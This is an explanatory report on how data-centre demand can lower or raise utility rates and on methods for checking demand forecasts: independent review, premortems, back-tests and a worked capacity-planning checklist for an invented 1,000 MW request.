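The consultancy Brattle and the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a non-profit that works on grid planning, modelled what happens when a 500 MW customer joins a utility with 3 GW of load. *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*, Volts' interview with the researchers, reports that the same customer could cut everyone else's rates by about 6 per cent or raise them by about 9 per cent. The result depended mainly on whether the grid had spare capacity, whether the customer used the power it had asked for, and what it paid under the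 tariff.

A new customer can lower or raise other customers' bills, depending on whether the utility has to build capacity to serve it. In a hypothetical example, existing customers pay $2 billion a year and the new customer will pay $250 million. If spare capacity keeps the cost of serving the new customer to $130 million, the remaining $120 million lowers existing customers' bills by 6 per cent. If the utility has to build and the cost is $430 million, existing customers pay another $180 million, an increase of 9 per cent.

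Historical estimates of how data centres affect electricity prices also conflict. EPRI's *Have data centers raised your electric bill* (2026) finds that data centres modestly lowered average American rates between 2015 and 2024. Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania studied 42 utilities from 2020 to 2025 and estimated that data centres had raised household prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, about 4 per cent of the total increase, according to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. The results may differ because spare capacity was running out by the later period, but the studies also used different methods and samples.

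### Independent review

A reviewer is most useful when they have no stake in the answer, can see the underlying data, and make their own estimate before looking at the original. They also need to reach the person making the decision, which the German air force's experts failed to do before the Stalingrad airlift.

The evidence that review helps comes from individual cases. E3 (2025) reports that Georgia Power's own expected additions fell by 6 GW between the second and third quarters of 2025, which supported the doubts of Georgia's regulatory staff. Since the OpenAI contract, however, the staff's advice to build much less may still prove wrong. London Economics International was independent of the utilities it criticised, but it badly underestimated the supply of chips. An independent review therefore needs the same checks as the original estimate.

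### Premortems

In a premortem, the leader asks the team to imagine that the project has failed spectacularly, and each person writes down reasons for the failure alone. They then take turns reading one out, starting with the project manager, until they have a full list to use in revising the plan. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, argued that this makes it safe for people with doubts to speak up.

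Klein wrote that imagining an event had already happened made people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying its causes. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the 1989 experiment behind this figure counted the reasons people gave but didn't assess their quality.

The few later experiments are more encouraging. Collins describes one in which 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown, and a premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In another, 101 experienced managers and engineers looked for risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others brainstormed. A panel of experts judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and that they suggested more effective changes.

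Lower confidence doesn't necessarily lead to a better plan. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 participants who made sports predictions, pursued health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made them less confident but more inclined to blame failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and no more likely to do anything about it. *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, 2018) failed to replicate an earlier finding that students became less overconfident after listing reasons they might do badly in an exam.

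Results with AI models are mixed too. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that asking agents to search for bugs before estimating their chance of success cut the error in their estimates by 28 per cent for a GPT model and 35 per cent for a Claude model. But *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found that a prompt that included a premortem didn't significantly improve models' forecasts. The bug search may have helped because the agents had finished work to inspect.

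A premortem takes an hour or two, so it is worth doing even on this evidence. The leader should ask specifically for failures that the team itself could cause, and each reason the team lists should lead to a check, a change or a trigger.

### Scheduled back-tests

Planners should set the date of a back-test when they make the forecast, and save the forecast with its definitions. Otherwise they may check only the forecasts that turned out well, or change what they were counting.

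The newsvendor rule makes forecasts testable. A utility that plans for the 75th percentile of its demand forecast should run short about one time in four. If it has made 20 independent plans and never run short, its forecasts are almost certainly too high, since accurate forecasts would produce that record only about 0.3 per cent of the time. Small samples provide much weaker evidence, because even a forecaster whose 80 per cent ranges are accurate has a one-in-eight chance of seeing four or more of ten outcomes fall outside them.

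Finding an error doesn't guarantee a better forecast. The western utilities lowered their forecasts after 2008 and still overestimated demand. A back-test should therefore come with a rule for what to change, such as replacing the derating factor if it is off by more than 10 percentage points.

### A checklist, applied to an invented proposal

In this invented example, a developer asks a utility in January 2027 to supply 1,000 MW starting in January 2030. The utility has 400 MW to spare and wants to build a 600 MW gas plant for the rest.

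| Question | What the invented proposal offers | Adequate? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim specific enough to turn out wrong? | "1,000 MW by 2030", which could mean the connection or the peak load | No |
| Will everything it needs arrive on time? | The gas plant takes four years, so it would open a year late | No |
| How did similar plans turn out? | The utility has records, but none for a site above 100 MW | Partly |
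| Does independent evidence agree? | Chip orders and building permits cover 400 MW | For 400 MW |
| Does the planning level reflect the cost of both errors? | The utility plans for the full request | No |
| Are there triggers early enough to act on? | None | No |
| Will whoever supplied the numbers pay for errors? | An 80 per cent minimum bill for 12 years, but no collateral | Partly |
| Has an outsider repeated the calculation, and is there a date for a back-test? | Only the utility's own staff have checked it | No |

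The project may be genuine, but the evidence supports only 400 MW of it. Suppose an outside reviewer estimates a 20 per cent chance that the site never opens, a 30 per cent chance that it peaks at 400 MW, 35 per cent at 700 MW and 15 per cent at 1,000 MW. When demand can take only certain values, the planner chooses the smallest one whose cumulative probability reaches the target, as Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Capacity Planning for Short Life Cycle Products* explains. If a megawatt of shortfall costs three times as much as an idle megawatt, the target is 75 per cent. Demand has a 50 per cent chance of being 400 MW or less and an 85 per cent chance of being 700 MW or less, so the utility should plan for 700 MW. Its expected cost of error is then equivalent to 365 idle megawatts, compared with 485 if it plans for 1,000 MW and 665 if it plans for 400 MW.

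The utility can commit to the 700 MW in stages. It can offer 400 MW from its spare supply for 2030, once the developer has posted collateral, and pay to reserve a turbine for a 300 MW plant. To have that plant running in January 2032, it must order by January 2028. It could order only if, by December 2027, the developer has signed a contract for the extra 300 MW, posted two years of minimum bills and started the foundations of the second building. If the developer misses that date, the utility sells the reservation.
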